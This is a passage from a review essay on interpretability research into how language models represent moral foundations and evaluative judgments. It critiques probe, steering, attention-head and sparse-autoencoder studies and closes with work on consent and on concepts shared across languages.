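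Reblitz-Richardson computed directions for the 7-billion-parameter model from 30 of the original Moral Foundations Vignettes, five per foundation, and compared them with directions from the sentence pairs. The two directions for the same foundation had cosines between 0.07 (authority) and 0.21 (liberty). These are lower than the average of 0.41 between directions for different foundations within the sentence pairs, which was computed by the same method but at another layer. The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because an average of five vignettes is noisy and the directions within each set shared a neutral baseline, which inflates their similarity. Reblitz-Richardson takes the positive values as evidence that the directions belong to the model and not to one dataset. To support separate concepts, the two care directions would also have to resemble each other more than the care direction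 from one dataset resembles the loyalty direction from the other. The paper does not report that comparison.

The six moral directions may overlap partly because moral sentences are usually more emotional than their neutral counterparts, so all six probes may partly detect emotional charge. The non-moral set cannot rule this out. Only one of its six concepts, sentiment, is emotional, and the others, such as tense and number, are not, so a shared emotional component would not appear in their cosines. A suitable test would use several emotional but non-moral contrasts, such as a terrifying storm, a disgusting meal and a joyful reunion, each paired with a neutral counterpart. If their directions also had cosines near 0.26, emotional charge would be enough to explain the result. Reblitz-Richardson mentions this control but did not run it.

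*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) added emotional content to moral scenarios and found that most models rated an act as more acceptable when the emotion was positive and less acceptable when it was negative. Only one of the human annotators showed the same full pattern. The part that moral concepts share might also reflect approval and disapproval of every kind. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) supports this possibility, because it found that many models rate a sentence as less grammatical when it describes an immoral act.

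### Whether the directions follow the theory's groups

Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty resemble one another, and that loyalty, authority and sanctity do too. Two of Reblitz-Richardson's results cannot be evidence for or against this prediction, although they seem relevant to it.

The six directions span five "effective dimensions" at every layer, meaning that five independent axes are needed to capture 90 per cent of the variation among them. Five is the highest possible value because the method first subtracts the average direction, and six vectors measured from their own average can vary along at most five axes, just as two points measured from their midpoint lie on one line. Six random directions also reach five, as do the probes on the untrained model. The result rules out near-identical directions, which the cosines had already done, but it is not evidence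 of moral structure.

The other is a significance test of the theory's grouping. It compares the similarity within the two predicted groups with the similarity between them, then counts how many other divisions into two groups of three do at least as well. The six foundations can be divided this way in only 10 ways, so even if the predicted division had come first, its p-value would have been 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05. No data could have produced a significant result, so the lack of one doesn't count against the theory.

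In OLMo-2 1B, foundations in the same predicted group were on average no more alike than foundations in different groups, with differences in average similarity between −0.014 and 0.007. The predicted division never ranked higher than fourth of the ten divisions. Reblitz-Richardson also clustered the 7-billion-parameter model's hidden states for moral sentences without using the foundation labels. The clusters barely matched the foundations, scoring at most 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A probe can find the foundations, but the model's hidden states for moral sentences differ mainly in other ways.

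People's questionnaire answers show the predicted groups. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) uses a sample of 1,282 Norwegians, in which scores for care and fairness have a correlation of 0.61, and those for loyalty, authority and sanctity have correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 with one another. Fairness and authority are almost unrelated, at 0.08. In the models Yu and colleagues studied, however, fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of 14 cases. The questionnaire measures which values the same people endorse, while the model comparison measures which texts produce similar hidden states. Texts about fairness and authority both mention rules, courts and employers, which may be enough to make their hidden states similar.

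The two studies of models agree more closely than their summaries suggest. Yu and colleagues found that loyalty and authority nearly coincide in all 14 models, with distances between 0.06 and 0.27, while care and sanctity are farther from the other concepts. Loyalty and authority are also the most similar pair in two of the three layers for which Reblitz-Richardson reports every cosine, and fairness is closer to authority than to care in all three. Reblitz-Richardson emphasises that care and sanctity clustered together in 10 of 16 layers, and suggests that both concern protecting something vulnerable. In those three layers, however, their cosine is below the average for all pairs. The clustering method may have grouped them because neither fits well with loyalty, authority and liberty. If so, the evidence for separate directions is strongest for care and sanctity and weakest for loyalty and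 authority, and fairness is hard to separate from obedience to rules.

### What happens when two foundations conflict

Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on 300 short dilemmas, 20 for each pair of foundations. In one care-versus-authority dilemma, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. If the model builds its representation of a dilemma from the concepts involved, the direction for care-versus-authority dilemmas should lie partly in the plane formed by the care and authority directions.

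A dilemma's direction reflects its own two moral foundations to a small extent. Averaged over all layers of OLMo-2 1B, 9.1 per cent of the direction's squared length lay in the plane of those two foundations, compared with 3.9 per cent for planes of foundations not involved in the dilemma. The 3.9 per cent is a better baseline than the roughly 0.1 per cent expected for a random direction, because it includes whatever all moral directions share. Dilemmas that had a foundation in common were also more similar to each other than those that did not, with cosines of 0.27 and 0.20 at the layer where the difference was largest. Both results are evidence of foundation-specific information, since the matching plane would not be expected to fit better if there were only a single moral signal. That information may still be vocabulary, because dilemmas about care mention pain and patients, as do care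 sentences.

About 90 per cent of each dilemma direction lies outside the space spanned by the six foundation directions. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this remainder to the conflict itself and concludes that the model represents moral tension and not a settled judgment. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. Elsewhere the paper attributes most of the difference between dilemma and foundation directions to style, because dilemmas are short narratives and the foundation sentences are plain statements. It doesn't compare dilemmas with equally narrative stories that contain no conflict, so the remainder could come from either conflict or style. The two foundations in each dilemma do contribute about equally to the part of its direction that lies in their plane. But the probes only had to distinguish dilemmas from neutral text, which requires no verdict, and we would expect equal contributions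 from texts that mention both considerations.

### What pretraining creates and later training changes

Both studies trace these directions to pretraining. In OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine between the directions for different foundations rose from 0.06 before training to 0.18 after 1,000 steps and 0.34 after 5,000, then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000. The part they share thus formed quickly, and the foundations then became somewhat more distinct.

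Yu and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models and found that post-training reshapes the existing structure in ways that depend on the developer. The separation for care increased by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the separation for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. All five foundations became less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.09 to 0.34, while the separations in Llama-3.1-70B hardly changed. These comparisons use the base model's best layer, which puts the tuned version at a disadvantage, so the increases are more convincing than the decreases. The directions also became more consistent in both Llama models. The share of layers in which they pointed the wrong way fell from 33 to 4 per cent in the 8B model and from 25 to 3 per cent in the 70B model.

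### Steering with foundation directions

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) measured how clearly a direction separates texts and how well it steers the model for 50 behaviours, and found no meaningful relationship between the two. Whether a model uses its foundation directions therefore has to be tested separately.

Yu and colleagues steered all 14 models while they answered the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks for ratings from 1 to 5. They added a multiple of a foundation's direction to the hidden state at the last token of each question, using seven strengths from −20 to +20 per cent of a hidden state's typical length. They calculated the average rating from the probabilities the model gave to the five digits. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose nearly in proportion to the strength. Accuracy on a general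 knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked, so the steering did not simply damage the models.

The test that 68 of the 70 combinations passed was fairly lenient. The researchers tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest rise among those that met their criteria, so a combination needed only one qualifying layer to count. A small push in almost any direction also tends to change a model's output roughly in proportion to the size of the push, and about half of these changes will be upward. Some of the effects are very small. For the base version of Mistral-7B, the reported slope is 0.13, so the strongest setting moved the rating by about 0.03 points on the five-point scale. For the instruction-tuned version, the slope is 2.62, which corresponds to about half a point.

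The main result also counts only the score for the foundation being steered, so a direction that made a model prefer higher digits in general would raise all five scores and pass every time. Andersen and Dichas found related problems when they gave six models a Norwegian version of the older questionnaire. Three models failed an attention check, and their flat answers came close to human averages without following the content of the questions. Another model, Qwen3-8B, had a 99 per cent chance of passing the check, but this fell to about 30 per cent when the researchers reversed the numbering of the scale, which suggests that it was responding more to the digits than to their meaning.

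When Andersen and Dichas steered Gemma 4 with a loyalty direction, its loyalty score rose by 5.7 points on a scale from 6 to 36. The effect was not specific to loyalty, since authority rose by 8.4 points and sanctity by 5.9. Nor was it a general preference for high numbers, since care and fairness fell by nearly 8 points each. Steering in the opposite direction should have lowered the loyalty score but raised it by 1.0. These results show why the scores for the other foundations need to be reported. They do not show that the directions of Yu and colleagues are equally unspecific, because Andersen and Dichas built their direction from a single pair of sentences and used one fixed layer, a much cruder method than averaging 200 vignettes.

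Yu and colleagues' second experiment avoids some of these weaknesses. They built a direction from authority towards care, chose the layer using the moral questionnaire, and then tested the direction on a different questionnaire, the Schwartz Portrait Values Questionnaire. Steering towards care should raise scores for universalism and benevolence and lower scores for tradition and conformity. The scoring subtracts each respondent's average rating, so a preference for high digits cancels out. The changes had the predicted sign in 76 per cent of 84 cases.

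Those cases are far from independent, because two of the six outcomes are largely combinations of the other four, and subtracting the average means that a rise in one value lowers the rest. Counting models instead is fairer. Ten of the 14 followed the prediction on at least five of the six outcomes, and four mostly did not. If each model's answers had moved together in a random direction, ten or more models would have followed the prediction about one time in eleven. On a single question about political views, only 4 of the 14 models moved as predicted, although several instruction-tuned models did not move at all. Most models therefore show suggestive evidence of transfer, and some show none.

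None of these experiments compares the foundation directions with other directions of equal size. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) made that comparison for non-moral tasks. In a Llama model, the intended direction had an effect of 0.82, and none of four alternatives exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, the intended direction had an effect of 0.54, compared with 0.61 to 0.67 for three directions built for comparison and 0.18 for a random one. If the random direction had been the only control, the Qwen result would have looked specific to the intended direction. Reblitz-Richardson's own steering of the 7-billion-parameter model affected the targeted foundation more than the others, but it also lacked such controls, and its largest effects came from pushes far outside the model's normal range. Liga and colleagues included random directions when they steered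 with other moral contrasts.

Sparse autoencoder features give some idea of what the foundation directions contain. In four models, Yu and colleagues steered with the sum of the ten features most similar to each foundation's direction. In 17 of 20 cases, this moved the questionnaire score more than the original direction did. Another language model described the features from the texts in which they were most active, and people checked the descriptions. Some descriptions fit their foundation well, such as graphic accounts of extreme suffering for care. But the features listed under authority in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct include mentions of assistants and their job titles, and one listed under fairness responds to the quality of scientific studies. These topics often occur near authority or fairness in writing, but a text can discuss them without raising a moral question.

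Questionnaires are poorly suited to distinguishing a direction for a moral concept from a direction for the related topic. An item about care will typically mention suffering or compassion, so a direction that strengthens the model's associations with those words could raise its rating of the item just as a direction for care would. A controlled steering result on a questionnaire can show that a direction influences what the model endorses, but not whether the direction represents a moral foundation or only its vocabulary.

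The envelope story would be a better test. Weakening a fairness direction should change the model's verdict on the foreman but not its verdict on a story about cruelty. Weakening a direction built from harmless sentences about wages and bonuses should not have that effect. No one has yet published results from steering a foundation direction on stories of this kind.

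## Whether moral verdicts depend on moral content or on the word "morally"

An attention head that changes how a model completes a moral sentence may respond to the moral content, to bad conduct of any kind, or just to the word "morally". In November 2026, Liga and colleagues reported tests of these three explanations on 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The models have 1 to 14 billion parameters, and seven are instruction-tuned versions of the other seven.

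The explanations lead to different predictions. A head that responds to moral content should matter more for cruelty than for bad manners, whether or not the prompt contains "morally". A head that responds to any judgment of conduct should matter equally for both, and less for a phrase that involves no such judgment, such as one about a poor harvest. A head that responds to the word "morally" should matter for all three phrases, but only when the word follows them.

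### Comparing moral failings with other failings

To tell the explanations apart, the researchers needed phrases that call for a judgment but not a moral one. They wrote six kinds of minimal pairs and kept 227 pairs.

| Kind of pair | Pairs kept | Example (better / worse version) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Prudence (the agent's own interests) | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
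| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
| Aesthetics | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought |

Five people who did not know the intended categories rated 242 candidate pairs. For each pair, they said which version was better and whether it judged anyone's conduct, and scored from 0 to 3 how much the difference concerned each of the five standards. A pair stayed only if at least four raters agreed with both the intended answer and the intended standard. The remaining moral pairs had an average moral rating of 2.8, compared with 0.2 for the pairs about the other four standards.

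Each phrase appears once followed by "is morally" and once followed by only "is". Two fixed sentences come first, one describing a sunny day as good and the other describing a flat tyre as bad, because without them an evaluative word would rarely follow "is" alone. The model's score for a phrase is the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable" and "good", minus that of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong" and "bad". If comforting the child scores 0.5 and mocking the child scores −0.3, the model's preference for the better version is the difference, 0.8.

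These preferences answer part of the question by showing that the models reach moral verdicts without the word "morally". Without it, the typical model's preference was 0.71 for moral pairs, 0.68 for the other norms and 0.64 for descriptive pairs. Adding the word raised the preference to 1.00 for moral pairs and lowered it to 0.37 for descriptive pairs, which the word doesn't suit. The preference for the other norms barely changed, at 0.69.

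### How to compute a head's share of the effect

To find out which heads produce these preferences, Liga and colleagues used activation patching, copying one head's output at a time from the better version of a pair into the run on the worse one. They then divided the size of each change in score by the total for all heads:

share of a head on a pair = |effect of that head| / sum of |effects| of all heads

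If a model had three heads with effects of 0.06, −0.03 and 0.01, their shares would be 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The shares would be the same on a pair where all three effects were twice as large, so pairs can be compared even when one kind of text produces larger effects in every head.

The researchers chose the heads in an earlier search that used 73 other moral pairs, all ending in "is morally", and 32 descriptive pairs. In each model, they picked the ten heads whose effects on the moral pairs most exceeded their effects on the descriptive pairs. They then measured the combined share of these "located heads" on the new pairs and divided the average for moral pairs by the average for the other norms. A ratio of 1 means the heads contribute equally to both. Before running any model on the new pairs, the researchers decided to treat ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 as no meaningful difference.

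### The same heads serve moral and other judgments

Across the 14 models, the ratio was 1.00 with "morally" in the prompt (97.5 per cent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word it was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so the heads contributed slightly less to moral judgments than to the others. Although the heads were selected for their large effects on moral prompts, they contributed about as much to judgments about campsites and party manners.

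The next table compares the located heads with ten randomly chosen heads. A value of 5 means the located heads have five times the random heads' share.

| Kind of phrase | With "morally" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Other norms | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Good or bad luck for a person | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Quality of a thing or situation | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The values in the right-hand column show that these heads don't respond only to the word "morally". The first two rows are evidence against a special role for moral content. The third row comes from 58 extra pairs in which something good or bad happens to someone but nobody's conduct is at issue, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without "morally", the heads contributed as much to these pairs as to judgments of conduct. They therefore appear to belong to a general evaluation circuit, which is broader than the second explanation predicted.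 Three language models, not people, checked the labels of these 58 pairs.

The result depended little on the form of the prompt. The heads' share remained four to five times the random share when the prompt ended in "socially", when it asked directly whether something was good or bad, and when it omitted the introductory sentences and followed the phrase with "is". The ratio of moral to other norms stayed between 0.86 and 1.14 in all these versions and in versions that ended in "morally" or "ethically" without the introductory sentences.

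The original search might have missed heads that are specific to moral content. To check, Liga and colleagues selected ten heads using a random half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half, then did the same with the other norms. Selected heads should slightly favour the kind of pair used to select them, because a model uses its heads a little differently on any two sets of texts. With "morally" in the prompt, the heads selected on moral pairs favoured moral pairs by a factor of 1.04, and the heads selected on other norms favoured those by 1.01. Without the word, the factors were 0.99 and 1.12. Selecting directly on moral pairs therefore did not reveal a moral circuit either.

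The heads could account for equal shares and still perform a different computation for each standard. A linear classifier applied to the located heads' output identified which of the five standards a pair involved with 83 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The accuracy was the same for ten random heads. The located heads therefore carry information about the standard, as other heads do, and they might use it in ways that the size of their effect does not show.

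### What happens when researchers remove the heads

Patching shows that a head can change a verdict, but not that the model depends on it. To test for dependence, Liga and colleagues replaced the output of the ten located heads with its average over all prompts. With "morally" in the prompt, this typically removed 23 per cent of the preference on moral pairs and 28 per cent on the other norms. Doing the same to ten random heads removed about 1 per cent.

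The same intervention had a larger effect on 400 one-sentence scenarios from the ETHICS collection, half labelled acceptable (such as training a dog to shake hands) and half unacceptable (such as smothering a crying baby). Removing the located heads reduced the difference in average score between the two groups by 37 to 39 per cent, depending on the prompt, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for random heads. This shows that the circuit matters for sentences the team did not write, but not whether it is specific to morality, because all 400 scenarios involve moral judgement.

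The models still ranked most scenarios correctly without the heads. The probability that an acceptable scenario scored higher than an unacceptable one fell only from 0.90 to 0.86 with one prompt and from 0.93 to 0.87 with another. The located heads therefore contribute much of the strength of a verdict, but other parts of the model retain most of the information about which act is worse.

The role of the located heads also depends on how the model gives its answer. When the prompt showed both versions of a pair and asked for option A or B, the models chose the better version about 90 per cent of the time. Removing the located heads reduced the preference on moral pairs by 24 per cent, against 5 per cent for random heads. But in only 6 of the 14 models did removing them have a larger effect than removing any of 20 random sets. In some models, these heads may be more important for expressing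 a verdict in words such as "good" and "wrong" than for reaching it.

A general evaluation circuit could also depend heavily on loaded words. "Comforting" sounds more pleasant than "mocking", and "greeting" sounds friendlier than "avoiding". Heads that merely passed on the pleasantness of the changed word would treat morals and manners alike, as these heads do. The paper gives no lexical baseline for its pairs. Between a fifth and a third of them change only a function word, which has little pleasantness to pass on, but the paper doesn't report results for those pairs separately. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the verdicts don't depend on the word "morally", but much weaker evidence that they don't depend on the words describing the act.

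### Features that respond to the word

The results for sparse autoencoder features were very different. Liga and colleagues used 14 autoencoders covering seven of the models. On the earlier pairs, each had between 37 and 222 features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. A researcher might reasonably have called these moral features.

On the new pairs, the features responded almost as strongly to descriptive phrases, such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally", as to moral ones, with average activity 0.70 to 0.99 times as high. Without "morally", their activity on moral phrases fell to between 1 and 33 per cent of its former level. In the ten autoencoders from deeper layers, "ethically" produced about 80 per cent of the response to "morally", "socially" about half and "logically" about a third. The features mostly detect the last word of the prompt, since they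 responded hardly more when the sentence opened with "Morally speaking" and ended in "is" than when it contained no such word.

Some features did respond to content. The researchers had selected a smaller set of features that separated moral pairs from other norms, and in 11 of the 14 autoencoders this set responded more strongly to moral phrases than to descriptive ones. Removing these features measurably changed the models' preferences in only one autoencoder.

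The team also searched the new pairs for features that separate moral phrases from phrases about other norms. As a baseline, they counted the features that separate two of the other kinds of norm from the remaining two, such as prudence and etiquette from aesthetics and evidence. With "morally" in the prompt, more features separated the moral phrases than in the baseline in 12 of the 14 autoencoders. This was true in only 3 without the word, and in none with "logically". Moral phrases therefore stand out mainly when the prompt contains "morally". This may be partly because the word suits those phrases best, since adding "socially" made the etiquette pairs stand out in 5 autoencoders, up from none without it.

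These autoencoders are a poor tool for finding what separates a good act from a bad one. The researchers measured how well each of them reproduced the difference between the hidden states of a pair's two versions:

R² = 1 − (squared length of the error) / (squared length of the true difference)

A value of 1 is perfect, and a value of 0 means doing no better than assuming that the two versions have identical hidden states. With "morally" in the prompt, the average was below 0 in 13 of the 14 autoencoders and 0.38 in the other. Without it, the averages ranged from 0.10 to 0.49. The result is a reason for caution about features with moral labels. It is not evidence that the models lack moral representations, because they may contain features for moral content that these autoencoders failed to learn.

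### What the models represent about morality in particular

The shared circuit does not mean that the models confuse morals with manners. Liga and colleagues gave the models five examples, then had them complete sentences that began with a phrase and "is a matter of". Depending on the model, the annotators' choice was the most probable of the words for the five standards in 81 to 92 per cent of cases. Without the examples, the figure was 54 to 76 per cent.

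The information is also present when nobody asks for it. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, a method that estimates from an intermediate layer which words the model is about to produce. At the best layer, after a phrase ending in a plain "is", the lens estimated a higher probability for words such as "morality" with a moral pair than with a pair for one of the other norms 95 to 99 per cent of the time.

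The lens also gives a direction for those words, which the researchers removed or swapped for the direction of another standard. In seven of the eight models, this weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11 per cent. It weakened the preference on other norms by about half as much or not at all. The direction comes from the words for the standards, not from the pairs, so the result cannot come from choosing the direction on the test data.

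But the scoring could also explain the small effect, because the 28 answer words include "moral", "ethical", "immoral" and "unethical". Removing the direction for "morality" and "ethics" might lower the probability of these four answers without making the model less likely to condemn the act. Repeating the measurement without the four words would show how much of the effect remains.

The evidence from individual neurons is less consistent. The team used half of the pairs to choose the 25 neurons in each layer that best separated moral pairs from other norms. On the other half, they replaced these neurons' activity with its average. Without "morally", the moral preference fell by 5 to 9 per cent in four Llama models, while the other preferences changed by no more than 3 per cent. But the moral preference rose by 7 to 13 per cent in four other models. Averaged over all 14 models, the change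 was about half a per cent for both moral pairs and other norms. The four declines may be little more than variation between models, unless the Llama models really are organised differently.

### Pairs with no loaded word

To test whether these neurons respond to loaded words, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs that differ only in a word with no pleasant or unpleasant meaning, such as "with" and "without", "before" and "after", or a number. For example, a pair might describe giving a patient an injection before asking her and after asking her. The team first confirmed that three language models' answers closely matched those of human annotators, then used the models to check the labels, which left 73 pairs.

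Removing the previously chosen neurons weakened the moral preference by 6 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B and 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while the preference on other norms rose by 1 and 2 per cent respectively. In those two models, the neurons' effect cannot come only from the changed word. The other 12 models showed no decline specific to the moral preference, relative to the size of their preferences. The neurons may also respond to unchanged words in the phrase, such as "patient". The team did not report the located heads' shares on these pairs. Those would have been more informative, because they would show whether the general circuit still works when the changed word has no pleasantness to pass on.

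A second set of phrase pairs changes only who bears the consequence. In one pair, the first phrase describes driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, which is a moral matter, and the second describes leaving your own unfastened, which is mainly a prudential one. Removing the chosen neurons weakened the preference on both about equally, by 5.9 and 5.4 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. These neurons seem to respond to the danger described, regardless of who faces it.

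The models nevertheless distinguished the twins. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, they judged the moral version more strongly, and they never judged it less strongly. A classifier trained on the main pairs gave the moral version the higher moral score in about 90 per cent of 35 twins. The researchers reasonably conclude that information about the standard does not merely follow the topic, but the twins do not rule out lexical cues. The two versions differ in exactly the words that refer to other people, such as "your child's", and these words are probably more common in the moral pairs used to train the classifier. A classifier that only counts words might also distinguish many of the twins.

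### Why earlier "moral neurons" may not be moral

Several groups had reported neurons or features for morality before this experiment. According to Liga and colleagues, *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits* (Schacht and Lanquillon, 2025) looked for neurons whose activity differs between moral and immoral statements, using neutral statements for comparison. *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?* (Liga and Yu, 2025) used pairs of prompts ending in "is morally" and also compared them with neutral prompts. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contrasted opposite descriptions of a value. *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* (Li, Teng and Wang, 2026) selected features that correlate with moral labels in a collection of texts.

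Liga and colleagues found three problems in their own early results that affect the interpretation of such studies. One is that raw effects make heads look more specific to morality than they are. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on moral pairs than on neutral ones, because the average effect across all heads was 2.25 times as large for moral pairs. The ratio was only 1.03 when the comparison pairs also ended in "is morally" and described breaches of other norms. Researchers who used only the neutral comparison could have concluded that most of the model was devoted to morality.

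Differences in the wording of prompts can also be mistaken for differences in moral content. The early neutral prompts mostly ended in "is typically" and the moral ones in "is morally". When the researchers swapped the last words, the average activity of the supposedly moral features rose from 0.001 to 0.096 on neutral phrases and fell from 0.150 to 0.007 on moral ones.

Choosing components and testing them on the same examples further exaggerates the results, because the selection favours components that happened to score well on those examples. One early analysis found features to be 17.85 and 19.56 times as responsive to moral content as to the comparison. Correcting for the selection reduced these ratios to 1.92 and 1.49.

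This weakens the case for calling the earlier neurons moral, though they may still affect moral answers. In the late layers of all 14 models, the neurons that respond when a moral act becomes unacceptable are largely the ones that respond when a prudent act becomes careless, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.94 between the two patterns. A neuron found by contrasting moral with immoral statements will therefore probably respond to other failings too, but nobody has tested the neurons from the earlier studies on the new pairs.

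Dasdan and colleagues labelled some neurons as ethics-related, but their work has a similar limitation because it leaves open whether these neurons help produce the moral answer.

### Whether this contradicts a shared moral component

Reblitz-Richardson found a shared component in the directions for six moral foundations, whose average cosine was 0.26. None of the non-moral concepts used for comparison was a norm for conduct, so this component could be shared by all judgments of what people do, not just by moral concepts. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the existence of a circuit that serves every kind of evaluation.

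Liga and colleagues made part of the missing comparison. In each model, they subtracted the average hidden state of unacceptable acts from that of acceptable ones, separately for moral pairs and for the other norms. The cosine similarity between the two resulting directions ranged from 0.72 to 0.94, and the direction from descriptive pairs was nearly as close to both. In all 14 models, adding a direction of this kind changed how the model evaluated moral, non-moral and descriptive phrases. So at least the part of a moral representation that distinguishes better from worse is mostly shared with other evaluations.

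The shared component could also include a signal that the text concerns morality, since the models clearly represent that information. Liga and colleagues subtracted the average for other norms from the average for moral phrases. Adding the resulting direction made the models more likely to call something a matter of morality, but in prompts that asked for a verdict, it lowered the score of every kind of phrase. In these data, whether something is a moral matter is partly confounded with whether it is bad.

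The two studies are therefore compatible if the component in Reblitz-Richardson's directions mixes general evaluation with moral subject matter. Researchers could measure the proportions by building directions for etiquette, prudence, aesthetics and evidence in the same OLMo models, using the same method as for the six moral directions. Cosines near 0.26 between the new directions and the moral ones would suggest general evaluation, while cosines near zero would suggest something particular to morality.

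Of the earlier component studies that Liga and colleagues discuss, only *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* compares moral content with another kind of norm, social convention. It derives its foundation directions from whole scenes, not from phrases ending in "morally", so the directions cannot be detectors of that word.

All of these experiments used English and models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The phrases were short, and the instruction-tuned models completed them as raw text, without the format they use in conversation. It is unknown whether a larger model relies on the same general circuit when it explains a moral judgment to a user.

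### Consent

Liga and colleagues do not report results separately for the moral pairs that concern consent. The shares could be equal for moral pairs as a group but unequal for those pairs, especially if few of the 80 pairs concern consent. Little has been published on how language models represent consent internally.

Models' behaviour suggests that they do not simply equate a lack of consent with harm. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) gave eight models a scenario from a study by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers. A customer buys something mainly to earn points for a trip and plans to give the item to charity. The clerk lies about what the product is in one version and about the points in the other. Each model answered in the role of many invented people, each of whom saw only one version.

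| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Lie about the product | Lie about the points |
|---|---|---|
| How much the lie mattered, people | 5.46 | 6.31 |
| How much the lie mattered, models | 5.00 | 6.41 |
| Whether the customer consented, people | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| Whether the customer consented, models | 2.08 | 2.42 |

People thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet they saw more consent in that case. The models' average ratings show the same pattern, and seven of the eight models individually rated consent higher in that case. If a model judged consent only by a general sense of how bad the deception was, it should have rated consent lower for the lie that mattered more.

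The models reproduced the direction of the effect better than its size. Their consent ratings differed by 0.35 points between the two versions, a third of the human difference, and were much lower than the human ratings in both. Sommers published the study in 2020, so the models may have learned its scenario or its result from their training text. Arbel studied only the models' answers, which cannot show whether a model represents consent internally or has only learned how people talk about fraud.

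Another behavioural test, *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (2025), has a consent and autonomy category that scores how well a model respects personal boundaries. In one example, a user asks how a character could pressure a spouse into an open marriage. A model could score well by recognising the word "pressure" and adding a warning, so the category doesn't test whether the model's responses depend on moral content.

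Consent is particularly well suited to testing with pairs of cases that avoid loaded words, because the order of events can decide whether someone consented. For example, a doctor might let students examine an unconscious patient after getting her permission the day before, or might ask her only the day after. The people, the examination and the physical outcome are the same in both cases, but the patient consented only in the first. If a probe or an intervention worked on many such pairs, but not on equally bad cases of injury or rudeness, that would be evidence that the model represents consent separately from harm and general disapproval.

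## How far models share ordinary concepts across languages

Experiments on English text cannot show whether a model represents the foreman's unfairness the same way when the story is in Chinese. Researchers know much more about how models handle ordinary words such as "flower", "small" and "lemon" in several languages, and those results suggest what to expect for moral concepts. If a model represented lemons separately in every language, it would be unlikely to share one representation of unfairness across them.

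### From the input language to the output language

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 models short lists of words with their Chinese translations. One list ended with the French word "fleur" (flower) and a blank. A model normally converts only its last layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The researchers applied the same conversion to the hidden states of earlier layers, a method called the logit lens, to see which word each layer would produce if it were the last.

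On average across 353 such prompts, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply, although the prompts contained no English. It then declined, and the Chinese word became more probable than the English one in the last five layers. Wendler and colleagues concluded that the models first process the input in its own language, then work with concepts, and finally choose words in the output language.

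Other methods have produced a similar picture. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They then measured how evenly each internal feature was active across the five languages:

score = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅)

Here p₁ to p₅ are the five languages' shares of the texts in which the feature is active. After rescaling, a feature that is equally active in all five languages scores 1, and one that is active only in Arabic scores 0. The average score was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the output. Models with only four layers did not show this pattern, so it may require a certain depth.

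### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published a detailed account of how the shared stage works in one case. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to approximate the model's feed-forward computations with learned features, then graphed how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

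In the French version, "petit" activates features for small size, and "contraire" activates features for opposites once the model has combined its tokens. Together, the two groups activate features for largeness. Other features respond to the opening quotation mark being in a French text and make the answer "grand" instead of "large" or 大. The English and Chinese graphs have the same structure. Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, though only 10 contributed enough to remain in the simplified graph for every language.

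The researchers then replaced one group of features at a time:

| Replacement | Claude's answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Features for synonyms in place of those for opposites | A synonym of "small", in the language of the prompt |
| Features for heat in place of those for small size | The opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
| Features for another language in place of those for the prompt's language | The opposite of "small", in the other language |

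In the first two experiments, the replacement features came from an English prompt but also worked in French and Chinese. This is good evidence that the three languages share these features, because features that belonged only to English should not have produced a sensible Chinese answer. However, the synonym features needed about six times their normal activity, which is far outside the model's usual range. The graph is also incomplete, because the features for opposites influence those for largeness partly by changing what the attention heads attend to, which the method cannot trace.

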